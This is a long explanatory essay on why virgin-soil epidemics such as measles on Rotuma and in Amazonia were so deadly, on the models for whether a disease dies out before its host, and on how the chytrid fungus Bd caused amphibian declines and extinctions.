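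Immune suppression may explain how so many Rotumans died, but it doesn't explain why so few Faroese did, since measles presumably suppressed their immune systems too. Panum often saw diarrhoea and violent stomach pains in Faroese who had just had measles. In patients who kept to a suitable diet and took medicine, these symptoms often disappeared as quickly as they had come. Either the Rotumans had more dangerous microbes, as Cant and colleagues suspect, or they had less help in getting through the same illness.

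Measles may not even have been new to the island. *A Recent Epidemic of Measles at Rotuma* (1913), a report of a talk to the Royal Society of Medicine, mentions that the late paramount chief remembered measles spreading across the whole island when he was a boy, and that relatively few people over 45 died. In the Faroes, by contrast, the death rate rose steeply with age. One explanation is that some older Rotumans were immune because they had survived the earlier outbreak. If so, fewer people caught measles in 1911 than the models assume, and those who did died at an even higher rate.

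The same report gives 489 deaths from all causes during the epidemic, including 326 from measles. The total was about a fifth of the island's population. Influenza broke out about three months after the measles and lasted a month, and mumps followed.

### 117 epidemics in the Amazon

A handful of islands, each with its own peculiarities, may not be typical. Walker and colleagues compiled a much larger set of 117 epidemics, which killed more than 11,000 people in 59 Indigenous societies of Greater Amazonia between 1875 and 2008. The median epidemic killed 18% of the population, with a range from 0.2% to 97%.

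The median death rate varied surprisingly little by disease, at 18% for measles, 20% for influenza and 19% for malaria. These illnesses are so different that we would expect the medians to be further apart if the biology of the pathogen mattered most. Some of the similarity may come from poor records, since people often guessed at the diagnosis and several diseases could strike at once.

Mortality fell with the time since a society's first lasting peaceful contact with outsiders. The best-fitting curve is

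mortality = 0.26 × e^(−0.036 × years since contact)

The fitted mortality rate starts at 26% and halves about every 19 years, reaching roughly 1% a century after contact. The fit is loose, because time since contact accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Among the Kayapó of Brazil, the only people with enough epidemics to follow over time, mortality halved about every six years.

A fall like this could come from growing immunity, as more people in each epidemic have been exposed to the disease before, or from better care, as clinics and vaccines tend to follow contact. The researchers could not separate the two. But they also found that mortality fell with the calendar year, whatever the time since contact. According to their model, a contact in 1963 led to a mortality of about 24%, and a similar contact in 2015 would lead to 10%. People first contacted in 2015 would have had about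 as little previous exposure as people first contacted in 1963, so growing immunity can't explain that part of the fall, but antibiotics and vaccinated visitors can.

The 10% figure is a projection from little data. The collection contains only four epidemics since 2000, and two of them were hepatitis, which seldom kills. It also leaves out some disastrous contacts because good records are lacking, including one with the Ayoreo as recently as 2008.

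### When everyone falls ill at once

Panum visited a farmhouse in the Faroese village of Fuglefjord where the daughter had just recovered from measles. He counted fourteen days forward from her rash and told the family to mark the date in their almanac. On that day the other nine people in the house all broke out in the rash, leaving only the daughter well.

Where measles is common, one or two children in a house fall ill, and immune parents and neighbours look after them. In a naive population the parents and neighbours are in bed as well. Patients with a high fever need water, and those with diarrhoea need a great deal of it, but somebody has to carry it, gather firewood and cook. A baby whose mother is too ill to feed it may starve even if its own measles is mild. After a week or two the stored food runs out, and nobody has been hunting or tending the crops. If the Rotuma models with immune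 suppression are right, this is also when the survivors' defences are weakest.

The attack rate and the case fatality rate are not independent, even though we multiply them as if they were. When more people are ill at once, each of them may be more likely to die. *Rapid mortality transition of Pacific Islands in the 19th century* tests this idea with a model in which three new diseases reach an island of 1,000 people and return fifteen years later. Census records suggest that several islands lost 20% to 70% of their population and then had no comparable crash. The model can reproduce this pattern without any genetic change, most easily if a disease becomes less deadly as more people are immune to it. Natural selection could produce the same pattern only if protective genes were already common on many separate islands before the diseases arrived, which seems unlikely.

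As immunity builds up, a disease might become less deadly for reasons other than having more healthy people to nurse the sick. Some diseases are more severe in adults, and in later epidemics the patients are mostly children. There is also evidence that people who catch measles through heavy exposure, as they might from several sick relatives in one house, die more often. A shortage of nurses, more adult patients and heavy exposure would all occur together in a first epidemic, and death records alone are not enough to separate their effects.

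Simultaneous illness does not always kill many people. When Panum reached the Faroese village of Tjörnevig, 80 of its 100 inhabitants had measles, yet the islands as a whole lost about 2% of their population. One possible reason is that the epidemic took months to pass through the villages, so there were usually healthy or recovered people nearby. Panum also remarks on how readily the Faroese helped anyone in need.

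Cases where outsiders nursed the sick are more direct evidence. In the two Ache groups with constant care, one of 25 people died in one group and none of 35 in the other. At the median Amazonian rate, about 11 of those 60 people would have died. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of care, because Walker and colleagues chose these groups as success stories.

The deaths that followed when care stopped are more telling. Catholic missionaries looked after another Ache community for a year, then went on holiday in 1975, and many people died. The same happened to the Yora of Peru when their missionaries left. In both cases the people and their genes were the same before and after, and the obvious change was the loss of care. We can't be sure it was the only change, since a new infection might have arrived at about the same time.

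In 2014, about 40 Txapanawa made contact in Brazil. Walker, Kesler and Hill (2016) write in *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* that respiratory infections followed, but the government reported no deaths. They argue that governments should seek contact with small isolated groups that are not growing, provided that a medical team can bring food and stay for a long time. Where only badly organised contact is possible, they recommend protecting the group's land instead.

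Modern hospitals can also hold deaths down in a large outbreak. In 2019, when only 31% of people in Samoa had been vaccinated, measles infected 5,707 Samoans and killed 83, a case fatality rate of 1.5%. Nearly a third of the patients went to hospital. The death rate was far below Rotuma's 14%, though this was not a virgin-soil epidemic, since measles had reached Samoa long before.

### Other kinds of inexperience

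The Faroese and the Rotumans were about equally new to measles, but the Rotumans, far out in the Pacific, may have met fewer other infections. Panum mentions a severe influenza epidemic in one Faroese village just before measles arrived there. Shanks and colleagues think this difference could matter because people who have fought off many respiratory infections may be less likely to get a fatal pneumonia after measles.

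Their best example comes from British recruit camps early in the First World War, where measles killed more than 10% of the soldiers from the isolated Scottish Highlands who caught it. Most of their comrades from the cities had already had measles as children. The army presumably fed these men, so hunger is an unlikely explanation, though crowded barracks may have increased the death rate. The idea fits Rotuma less well, because the main complication there was bowel disease, not pneumonia.

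Old army figures may also be unreliable. Shanks and colleagues put the case fatality rate of measles among American soldiers in the Civil War at 2%, whereas Jones gives more than 20% for the same war.

Shanks and colleagues also doubt that poor nutrition explains the Pacific disasters. Death rates there fell quickly after the first epidemic, and diets are unlikely to have improved that fast. More people may have been able to nurse the sick in the second epidemic, because everyone who had survived the first was immune.

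The Faroes epidemic comes closest to showing how deadly measles is to people with almost no immunity when little else goes wrong. The rural population had enough food, a few doctors and helpful neighbours, and about one person in 45 died. For one in five to die, as in Fiji, something else must also go wrong. The Amazonian cases suggest that a lack of food and nursing is often a large part of the cause, although nobody yet knows how much a lifetime without other infections adds.

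## Why do most diseases die out before their hosts do?

A pathogen that lives in only one species cannot survive without that species. As it kills its hosts, the remaining animals meet less often and each infected animal infects fewer others, so the disease tends to stop spreading while some hosts are still alive. This argument holds only under certain conditions, and the diseases that worry conservationists usually fail to meet at least one of them.

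### The threshold population

Suppose a population contains S susceptible animals and I infected ones. In the simplest model, any infected animal can meet any susceptible one, so the number of new infections depends on how many such pairs there are:

new infections per week = β × S × I

The transmission rate, β, is the chance that one particular infected animal infects one particular susceptible animal in a week. As *Breaking beta* (2017) points out, this single number combines how often two animals meet with how likely the infection is to pass between them when they do. Meanwhile some infected animals die and others recover with immunity. If a share γ of them does so each week, then

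removals per week = γ × I

The outbreak grows as long as new infections outnumber removals, which means as long as β × S is greater than γ. At the start all N animals are susceptible, and the ratio of the two rates is the basic reproduction number:

R0 = β × N / γ

The threshold population is γ/β, the size at which R0 equals 1. In a smaller population, each case leads to less than one new case on average, so the disease dies out.

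If a disease has a transmission rate of 0.001 and a removal rate of 0.2 a week, an infected animal stays infectious for five weeks on average. In a population of 1,000 animals, it infects one other animal a week, so R0 is 5. In a population of 100, it infects one every ten weeks, so R0 is 0.5. The threshold, where R0 is 1, is 0.2/0.001, or 200 animals. Transmission that slows as the population thins out is called density-dependent.

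An epidemic among 1,000 animals, however, continues after only 200 are still susceptible, because many others are already infected by then and go on infecting the rest for several weeks. By the equation used for the Rotuma outbreak, about 99.3% of the animals eventually catch a disease with an R0 of 5. If it kills every animal it infects, about seven survive. If it kills half of those it infects, about 500 survive and nearly all are immune.

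*Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (de Castro and Bolker, 2005) explains that in the simplest disease models, the parasite always goes extinct before its host. But the host counts as surviving in these models even if only seven animals are left, and a real population that small may not last long.

### Why measles needs a large population

An R0 above 1 lets an outbreak start but doesn't keep the disease going. A disease that leaves its survivors immune soon runs short of susceptible hosts and then depends on births to supply new ones. Below a certain population, called the critical community size, there are too few births to sustain the disease. For measles, epidemiologists usually put this size at a few hundred thousand people.

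The Faroe Islands had 7,864 inhabitants in 1846. Assuming 30 births a year per 1,000 people, about nine babies were born each fortnight, which is roughly the time between catching measles and no longer being infectious. To persist, measles would have had to infect some of those babies every fortnight, across seventeen islands, so it is unsurprising that the islands went 65 years without it. A city of 500,000 with the same birth rate produces about 580 babies a fortnight, so the chain of infection is much less likely to break.

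The critical community size is much smaller for diseases that can lie dormant in a host. The chickenpox virus stays in the nerves for life and can return decades later as shingles, so a grandparent can infect children born long after the last outbreak. *Integrating social behaviour, demography and disease dynamics in network models* (Silk, Hodgson and colleagues, 2019) lists hidden infection of this kind among the ways a pathogen can persist in a shrinking population. Another is reinfection, where hosts recover without becoming immune and can catch the disease again.

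### Bad luck in small populations

If seven animals survive an epidemic, there is a 1 in 64 chance that they are all of the same sex. With three survivors, the chance is 1 in 4. A hard winter might kill the last few, or they might be too far apart to find each other. Any of these could cause the population to die out even if the disease had already disappeared.

Deredec and Courchamp (2003) describe two thresholds: the number of hosts a disease needs to keep spreading, and the number the host species needs to keep breeding. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, put the smallest viable population at very roughly 50 to 500 animals. The disease in the example stops spreading below 200 hosts. If the species needs 300 to remain viable, the disease can doom it before running out of hosts, and more easily if the species was already rare.

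In the empirical studies that de Castro and Bolker reviewed, a small starting population and the presence of a reservoir were the most commonly cited reasons why a disease could cause extinction. These reasons reflect what researchers suspected more than what they observed. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues, 2011) reports that only one of the 43 papers in that review gave direct evidence that a pathogen had driven its host extinct.

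Chance can also save a small population, because the last infected animal may die before it infects another. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue in response to novel infectious diseases*, simulated epidemics animal by animal, running each set of conditions 2,500 times. Small populations lost the infection by chance more often than large ones, but they were still more likely to die out overall because chance also killed animals and eliminated useful genes.

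### When contacts don't fall with numbers

The threshold exists only because infected animals meet fewer others as the population shrinks. Some contacts don't work like that. An animal looking for a mate will keep looking when mates are scarce, and may end up with as many partners as before. Under frequency-dependent transmission, each animal has a fixed number of contacts, and what matters is the share of them that are infected:

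new infections per week = β × S × I / N

Here β is instead the number of animals that one infected animal would infect in a week if all its contacts were susceptible. To match the earlier example at 1,000 animals, β must be 1 a week. R0 is then β/γ, or 5, and does not depend on N. An infected animal infects five others whether it starts among 1,000 animals or among 100, where the density-dependent disease had an R0 of only 0.5. There is therefore no threshold population. Ferrari and colleagues note that in this model a lethal disease with an R0 above 2 should wipe out both its host and itself.

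Biologists usually assume that sexually transmitted diseases and those carried by insects behave this way, while the spread of diseases passed on by ordinary contact depends on population density. The contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, which spreads by biting, is hard to classify because devils often bite one another when they mate. The rule is not very reliable. In an experiment with two-spot ladybirds, a sexually transmitted mite spread faster in denser populations because the insects mated with more partners.

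### How real diseases spread

Measles and phocine distemper, a related virus of seals, fit neither model. The R0 of measles hardly changes with population size, as we would expect if transmission were frequency-dependent. If transmission depended on density, R0 should be much higher in a big city than in a small town. Yet within any one population, outbreaks of both diseases rise and fall as the density-dependent model predicts.

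Ferrari and colleagues think the answer lies in contact patterns. A child in a city of a million doesn't have a thousand times as many playmates as a child in a village of a thousand, so R0 is similar in both places. But each child has a limited circle of contacts, and once the others in that circle have had measles, the child can't pass the virus on.

To test this, they simulated epidemics on networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals in which only neighbours could infect each other. When some individuals had far more contacts than others, the disease often appeared frequency-dependent across networks of different sizes, even though transmission within each neighbourhood depended on density. We therefore need to know how the survivors' contacts change as one population shrinks, because we can't judge whether a species is safe by comparing large and small populations.

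Whether a disease dies out before its hosts do depends partly on how the survivors behave. Silk and colleagues point out that if animals stay in their old home ranges while their neighbours die, contacts become rarer and transmission falls. If they instead seek out new companions to keep the same number of contacts, transmission continues and extinction becomes more likely. Social animals could therefore be at greater risk.

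The way a population divides into groups also affects how disease spreads. Silk and colleagues simulated two small populations in which about the same proportion of possible contacts occurred. In one, the animals mostly kept to separate groups, and in the other they mixed more freely. Infection often stayed within one group in the divided population, and only the most infectious pathogens came close to wiping that population out. In the mixed population, all but the least infectious pathogens caused large declines. But division can also help a disease persist, because an outbreak may start in one group as it ends in another.

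Most evidence now supports a model between the two pure ones. *Systematic review of modelling assumptions and empirical evidence* (Hopkins, Fleming-Davies and colleagues, 2020) found 28 studies that had tested different formulas against real hosts and parasites, and in most of them a curve fitted better than either straight-line rule. Theory suggests a curve that rises with density when hosts are scarce and levels off when they are common. Some older results may also need re-examining. *Experimental investigation of alternative transmission functions* (2018) reanalysed data on parasites of trout and minnows that the original researchers had interpreted as showing no effect of density, and found that curves fitted the data better.

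Contacts between wild animals show a similar pattern. *Density-dependent network structuring within and across wild animal systems* (2025) combined 36 datasets on 58,667 animals, from crickets to elephants. Animals in crowded areas generally had more contacts, but in 75% of the comparisons the effect was weaker at high densities than at low ones. The effect of density on how much animals shared space was about twice as strong as its effect on how much they socialised. Parasites that animals pick up from shared ground should therefore depend more on density than those passed on when animals meet.

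If transmission generally follows such a curve, a common animal could lose half its numbers without slowing the disease much, but transmission would fall once the animal became rare and most needed protection. There is little evidence for that fall, though, because contacts in a reasonably healthy population do not show how the last fifty animals of a species would behave.

### Reservoirs

All of this assumes that the pathogen has nowhere else to live. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* (2006), a paper on the Tasmanian devil, reports no known case of a pathogen confined to one host species driving that species entirely extinct. Where disease had caused an extinction, another host usually carried the pathogen with little harm. This fits the threshold argument well, but McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, warns that firm evidence about past extinctions is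 extremely hard to gather, so some cases may have gone unrecognised.

A reservoir can drive a species extinct even if its members never infect one another. Suppose a population of 10,000 animals would grow by 10% a year without the disease, but another species in the same forest carries the pathogen harmlessly. Each year it infects 30% of the threatened animals, and 90% of those die, which is 27% of the population. Since 1.10 × 0.73 is 0.803, the population shrinks by about 20% a year. About 1,100 animals remain after ten years, about 120 after twenty, and fewer than one after 42.

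The danger to each animal doesn't fall as the population shrinks, because the reservoir stays as large as ever. If a population would otherwise grow by 10% a year, infection from outside will eventually drive it extinct by killing more than about 9% of the animals each year, even without a dramatic epidemic.

Fenton and Pedersen (2005), in *Community Epidemiology Framework for Classifying Disease Threats*, derived a general version of this condition. Let r be the rate at which the threatened species can reproduce and d the rate at which infected animals die. The species goes extinct if

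rate of infection from the reservoir > d × r / (d − r)

If r is 0.1 a year and d is 0.5 a year, so that infected animals live for two years on average, the reservoir must infect susceptible animals at a rate of 0.125 a year to drive the species extinct. If infected animals die very quickly, the required rate falls almost to r. If d is smaller than r, infected animals can replace themselves before they die, and infection from the reservoir cannot drive the species extinct at any rate.

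The formula doesn't include transmission within the threatened species, because rare animals hardly ever infect each other. But when Fenton and Pedersen added chance to the model, rapid spread within the species could also cause extinction. A single infection from outside might start an epidemic large enough to wipe out the population.

A reservoir's role can be hard to detect. Rabies was so common in Africa's side-striped jackals that researchers thought the jackals sustained it on their own. Closer monitoring showed that there were too few susceptible jackals for that, and that domestic dogs kept reintroducing the virus. Fenton and Pedersen's model implies that in such a case, blocking transmission from dogs to jackals could greatly reduce the disease, while blocking transmission among jackals would achieve little.

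The environment can also be a reservoir. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease of hibernating bats, has eliminated several North American species from parts of their range since 2006. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, explain that the fungus can survive in caves without any bats, so a bat that hibernates there may catch it even if few others remain. European bats seem to have lived with the same fungus for thousands of years, which shows that a reservoir is dangerous only to hosts that the pathogen harms badly. The chytrid fungus of amphibians persists with the help of both the environment and animal hosts, since it spreads through water and lives in frogs that tolerate it.

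Balstad and Baskett's simulations match the theory on this point. When infection depended only on local density, the disease often disappeared and the population recovered. Adding a small, constant risk of infection from outside generally increased the population's chance of extinction.

Their model also allowed the hosts to evolve. Without a reservoir, a gene that gave tolerance but lowered fitness in other ways could slightly increase the risk of extinction as it became more protective, because tolerant animals survived their infections and kept the disease circulating when it might otherwise have died out. With a reservoir, the disease would persist anyway, so more protective genes reduced the risk.

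### Does it pay a pathogen to be mild?

Balstad and Baskett did not let the pathogen evolve, as real pathogens do. The trade-off theory of virulence assumes that a strain which multiplies faster inside its host is more infectious but also kills sooner, leaving less time to spread. Under that assumption, the most successful strains fall between the mildest and the deadliest. This is a more limited claim than the common belief that a pathogen will eventually become harmless because killing its host is bad for it.

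Here are three imaginary strains in a population of 1,000 susceptible animals:

| Strain | Transmission rate (β) | Removal rate (γ) per week | R0 | Threshold population | New cases minus removals, per case per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 3 | 333 | 0.2 |
| Intermediate | 0.001 | 0.2 | 5 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Severe | 0.002 | 1.0 | 2 | 500 | 1.0 |

The intermediate strain outcompetes the other two in the long run because only it can still spread when just 250 susceptible animals are left. It may still be very deadly, since natural selection favours the strain that causes the most new infections, regardless of the harm to the host. The textbook example is the myxoma virus in Australian rabbits, which became less lethal but not mild.

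In the first weeks, though, the severe strain spreads fastest. Susceptible animals are everywhere, so it matters little that each victim dies within a week. Milder strains gain an advantage only when hosts become scarce, and a naive population may have lost most of its members by then. MacPhee and Greenwood make the related point that a disease would have to strike with highly lethal strains before weaker ones arose and became common.

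The trade-off also doesn't protect a species that the pathogen can spread without. West Nile virus circulates in birds, and people who catch it do not pass it on. Whether it kills them therefore has no effect on how well the virus spreads, so selection doesn't favor strains that are less harmful to people. The same is true for a threatened species that catches its infections from a reservoir. Selection shapes how the pathogen affects the reservoir host, and the harm to the threatened species is a side effect.

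### What it would take to end a species

MacPhee and an earlier co-author, Marx, worked out what a disease would need to cause an extinction. It would need a reservoir species that carries it stably, and it would need to infect its victims easily, including the age groups on which the population depends. It would also need to be what they call hyperlethal, killing 50% to 75%. That range apparently refers to those infected, since MacPhee and Greenwood give Ebola in humans as an example.

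Without a reservoir, a hyperlethal disease dies out because the few survivors are immune or widely scattered and it can't reach the next group of hosts. A reservoir lets it return when the survivors' young have grown up. If each outbreak infected every animal and killed 75% of them, three outbreaks would reduce 10,000 animals to about 160, assuming no population growth in between. That is already within the range where MacPhee and Greenwood expect chance to become a serious threat. They think extinction in a single epidemic is conceivable only under the most extreme conditions.

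Many diseases kill mainly the very young and the very old, and a population can often survive those deaths if its breeding adults live. Large mammals are less able to withstand such losses because they have long gaps between births and so take years to replace dead young.

These conditions make sense for a rapid extinction through repeated epidemics, but they are too strict as a general test. MacPhee and Marx reasoned from the features of an imaginary pathogen, not from a large set of known extinctions. A frequency-dependent disease might not need a reservoir. If there is a reservoir and the species breeds slowly, 27% of the population dying each year is enough to cause extinction, and a disease that infected most of the animals could kill that many with a case fatality rate well below 50%. Such a decline could take decades, and something else would probably be harming the species too. McCallum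 and colleagues think this is one reason biologists have probably underestimated disease as a cause of extinction.

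## How did a skin fungus wipe out amphibian species?

*Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd) is a fungus that lives in the skin of frogs, toads and salamanders and causes a disease called chytridiomycosis. It has probably driven more vertebrate species to extinction than any other pathogen, although biologists disagree about how many. Bd infects more than a thousand species and also survives in water, so it persists when one frog species dies out.

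### From a swimming spore to a stopped heart

Bd spreads as microscopic spores that swim towards a host by following chemical signals. *Germ Tube Mediated Invasion of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Amphibian Skin* describes the next steps. The spore absorbs its tail, grows a cell wall and develops inside the cells of the outer skin. These cells form in the deeper layers and move outwards as they fill with keratin, the tough protein in hair and nails. The fungus matures at the same pace as the cell around it and releases new spores near the surface. Some swim to other animals and some reinfect the same frog, so a frog's infection can get heavier even if it never meets another sick animal.

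A fungal skin infection is usually a nuisance for people, but frogs depend on their skin far more because they drink, partly breathe and take up salts from the water through it. Infected skin can grow to several times its normal thickness, according to Scientific American's *Amphibians wiped out before they are discovered*.

*Pathogenesis of Chytridiomycosis, a Cause of Catastrophic Amphibian Declines* (Voyles, Young and colleagues, 2009) showed how the disease kills green tree frogs. Sick frogs' skin transported salts less than half as well as healthy skin. Sodium in the blood fell by about 20% and potassium by about 50%. Heart muscle needs the right balance of these salts to beat, and the frogs died when their hearts stopped.

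To test whether the salt loss was causing the deaths or was only a side effect of dying, the team gave some of the sick frogs a salt supplement. These frogs could move a little and lived 20 hours longer than the others, according to Mongabay's *Scientists uncover mystery of how frog plague kills its victims* (2009). The gain was small, but a supplement doesn't repair the skin, so we wouldn't expect it to cure the disease. *Pathophysiology in Mountain Yellow-Legged Frogs (Rana muscosa) during a Chytridiomycosis Outbreak* reports similar salt losses outside the laboratory, in wild Californian frogs.

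### Where the fungus came from

There were two main explanations for why frogs began dying on several continents at about the same time. Bd might have lived everywhere for a long time and become deadly when the environment changed, or new strains might have reached animals with no defence against them. *Early-diverging fungal phyla*, a review of several groups of fungi, concludes that the genetic evidence favours the second explanation. Early studies found hardly any genetic differences between samples from Africa, Australia, Panama and North America, which would be odd if the fungus had lived on each continent for thousands of years. Later studies did find local strains, but some of these had no apparent effect on the local amphibians.

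*Recent Asian origin of chytrid fungi causing global amphibian declines* (O'Hanlon et al., 2018) compared whole genomes and traced the fungus Bd to the Korean peninsula, where it is more genetically varied than anywhere else. This variety points to an origin there because a long-established population accumulates mutations, and the few members that spread elsewhere carry only some of them. The researchers date the emergence of the deadly fungus to the early twentieth century, when the commercial trade in amphibians was expanding.

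Two of the main species suspected of spreading the fungus Bd are the African clawed frog, which hospitals once used for pregnancy tests, and the North American bullfrog, which people farm for food. Both can carry Bd without looking ill, so a buyer who checks only for sick animals would miss the infection.

The dates don't fit together perfectly. *Major Emerging Fungal Diseases of Reptiles and Amphibians* lists evidence of Bd in specimens from the United States in 1888 and Brazil in 1894, before the trade took off. One possible explanation is that these animals carried a different strain. Geneticists now recognise at least five major lineages of Bd, according to *Chytridiomycosis Outbreak in a Chilean Giant Frog (Calyptocephalella gayi) Captive Breeding Program*, and the most widespread is known as the global panzootic lineage. (A panzootic is the animal equivalent of a pandemic.)

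Other lineages of the fungus can also be dangerous. In *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage*, Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues (2024) used DNA from archived specimens and concluded that the arrival of a lineage called CAPE had caused the extinction of the Kihansi spray toad in the wild. The toad lived beside a single waterfall in Tanzania, and a dam was another obvious possible cause because it had reduced the spray soon before the toad disappeared.

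Trade restrictions could still help even though Bd has already reached most of the world. O'Hanlon and colleagues found every known lineage in traded species, as well as three hybrid strains. In The Scientist's *Origin of frog killing chytrid fungus found*, the biologist Karen Lips compares the remaining lineages to horses still in the barn.

### Two decades without a cause

Herpetologists noticed unexplained declines in the 1970s but took about twenty years to recognise that the problem was global. Scientists described the fungus Bd only in 1998, from frogs that had died in Australia in 1993 and Panama in 1994. The number of species in decline had peaked in the 1980s, so by 1998 the worst was over in many places.

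Lips, who had been studying frogs in Central America, gives a first-hand account in *Witnessing extinction in real time*. In December 1996 she returned to a protected forest with intact habitat and perfect weather for frogs. Some streams seemed fine, but others had far fewer frogs than before, and many of the animals she caught died in her hands. Over the next few weeks her team found dozens of dead and dying animals. They did not know whether infection or pollution was to blame, but they finally had bodies to examine.

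The delay was partly because biologists did not think fungi were very dangerous to land vertebrates. The theory of threshold populations also made them doubt that any disease could wipe out a species. Declines often had another plausible cause, too. When Australia's corroboree frogs declined in the 1980s, a researcher pointed to a drought, but later work showed that Bd had played a part.

### How many species has it ended?

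Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues published the best-known count of affected species in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity* (2019). They combined published research, the international Red List of threatened species and the judgement of amphibian experts, and concluded that chytridiomycosis had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, about 6.5% of the amphibian species that scientists had described.

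| Severity of decline | Species | Share of the 501 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct in the wild, confirmed or presumed | 90 | 18% |
| Numbers down by more than 90% | 124 | 25% |
| Smaller declines | 287 | 57% |

By comparison, they give totals of six species for white-nose syndrome in bats and 23 for West Nile virus in birds.

Losses were heaviest in Central America, Mexico and the Caribbean, with 228 species, and in South America outside Brazil, with 150. Asia, where the fungus probably originated, had none. We would expect this if Asian amphibians had adapted to the fungus, but researchers also know less about amphibian populations there.

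Large species that live in permanent water in wet regions declined most severely. The fungus dies when it dries out, and large amphibians take longer to mature, so they replace their dead more slowly. Species with small ranges also did worse. A widespread species is more likely to live in some places that don't suit the fungus, though it is also easier to confirm that a species has disappeared if it lived on only one mountain.

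A species can be infected with Bd without declining. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus* reports that 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species sampled for Bd had at least one infected member. That is far more than the number in decline, and most of the roughly 8,400 known amphibian species have never been sampled.

Lambert, Womack and colleagues (2020) questioned whether the evidence supported the figure of 501 species, though they did not deny that the disease had devastated amphibians. By the original team's own ratings, about 58 species were listed on expert opinion alone. For about 420, the evidence was circumstantial, such as other species in the same area declining at the same time. Only 23 had robust surveys from before and after the decline.

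The critics could not reproduce these ratings from the published data table. In the evidence columns, 22% of the cells were blank or unclear. More than half of the species got a different rating, and many fell to the lowest one. Even for the 23 species with the best evidence, the critics could not clearly confirm the rating in more than three-quarters of cases. They also worried that experts who study a disease may be too ready to blame it, and that habitat loss and other threats had received too little attention in the study.

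In *Response to Comment on “Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity”*, Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2020) replied that the table had never contained all of their evidence. They had drawn on 454 references and on experts who knew the animals and checked one another's assessments. They also argued that their critics' method was too strict, because it cast doubt on some of the best-documented cases, including the deaths of salamanders in northern Europe from a related fungus. Insisting on detailed surveys would also bias the count towards countries that can afford them.

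I think both sides have a point, but they are answering different questions. The critics showed that outsiders can't check the list species by species, and saying more evidence existed elsewhere doesn't solve that problem. But the unchecked cases aren't necessarily wrong. Many of these frogs disappeared before anyone had heard of Bd, so nobody could have tested them for it at the time. The 501 figure is best treated as an informed expert estimate.

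The number of extinctions is also uncertain. A 2024 review by McCallum and colleagues gives more than 70, but this is not an independent count because it cites the 2019 assessment. MacPhee and Greenwood wrote in 2013 that as many as 120 amphibian species might have gone extinct in recent decades, but that nobody knew how many of them disease had killed. *Ecophysiological Suitability of Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis in Mexico*, from 2025, repeats the figure of 90 but applies it to populations that became locally extinct, which would be a much smaller loss than 90 species.

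### The collapse at El Copé

These arguments are hard to settle because almost nobody was monitoring the frogs before they disappeared. El Copé, an area of cloud forest in central Panama, is an exception. Lips began surveys there in 1998 because the fungus was advancing through Central America from the north-west and she expected it to arrive. Her team walked along 100-metre lines, recording the amphibians they saw and taking samples.

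By July 2004 the team had tested more than 1,500 animals without finding Bd. If even 0.2% of the animals had carried it, they would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one case, assuming the samples were representative and the test reliable. They found the first infected frog that September.

Of the 74 amphibian species at El Copé, 30 disappeared. In *Epidemic disease decimates amphibian abundance, species diversity, and evolutionary history*, Crawford, Lips and Bermingham (2010) used genetic data to identify the lost species and found five that scientists had never described. The losses were local extinctions, and some of the species survived elsewhere. *Epizootic to enzootic transition of a fungal disease in tropical Andean frogs* describes a similar loss in a Peruvian valley, where 19 of 55 species disappeared after an outbreak.

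Longo, Lips and Zamudio (2023), in *Evolutionary ecology of host competence after a chytrid outbreak*, went back to 898 skin swabs from before and during the epidemic at El Copé to find out why some species survived. In the species that disappeared, 72% of the animals they tested were infected, compared with 48% in the species that persisted. The amount of fungus on each frog differed much more. Here are three of the most common species, with the load measured in spores' worth of fungal DNA:

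| Species | Share infected | Average load | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Atelopus varius*, a harlequin frog | 97% | 5,859 | gone by 2005 |
| *Espadarana prosoblepon*, a glass frog | 48% | 139 | survived in lower numbers |
| *Pristimantis cruentus*, a rain frog | 58% | 119 | survived in lower numbers |

Harlequin frogs carried, on average, more than forty times as much fungus as frogs of either surviving species. These averages are a little misleading, because a few very heavily infected frogs carried much of the fungus.

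The odds of infection were also about four times as high in species whose young develop in water as in those that breed on land. Before the fungus reached El Copé, researchers predicted which species would decline there, based on what had happened to frogs at other sites in Costa Rica and Panama. Their predictions were reasonably accurate, so the losses were not just due to chance. The same traits also make species vulnerable to habitat loss, but El Copé's frogs disappeared within months of the fungus arriving, which suggests that the disease was the cause.

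### Why the fungus outlasted the frogs

The harlequin frog was very common at El Copé, nearly always infected, and shed more spores than any other species. Longo and colleagues calculated that it contributed more to the spread of the disease than any other host. If Bd had lived only on harlequin frogs, it would have disappeared with them.

The fungus remained in the surviving frog species, which served as its reservoir. Four to six years later, the average fungal load across the community was below 100, but the fungus was still present and the surviving frogs had not returned to their earlier numbers.

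Tadpoles can also be a reservoir. Most of a tadpole's skin has no keratin, but its mouthparts do, so the fungus can live there without stopping the skin from taking up salts. A species' tadpoles can therefore go on releasing spores while its adults die, and the young frogs become vulnerable when they grow adult skin. Bd also spreads through water, so frogs can infect each other without meeting. The last few harlequin frogs on a stream might never have touched each other, but they shared the water with glass frogs and tadpoles.

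### How some frogs came back

Of the 292 surviving species whose trends Scheele and colleagues could assess, 60 showed some sign of recovery. Most of these recoveries were small increases in particular populations, and no species had recovered completely. A species that had lost more than 90% of its numbers had less than a 1 in 10 chance of recovering, other things being equal.

There are some exceptions. The mountain frog *Lithobates vibicarius* disappeared across its range in Costa Rica and western Panama in the late 1990s, and the Red List described it as possibly extinct. According to *Moving Beyond the Host*, a study of Costa Rican frogs, people found it again at a few sites six years later. It was breeding in large numbers even though Bd was still present. Since 2013 the Red List has classed it only as vulnerable.

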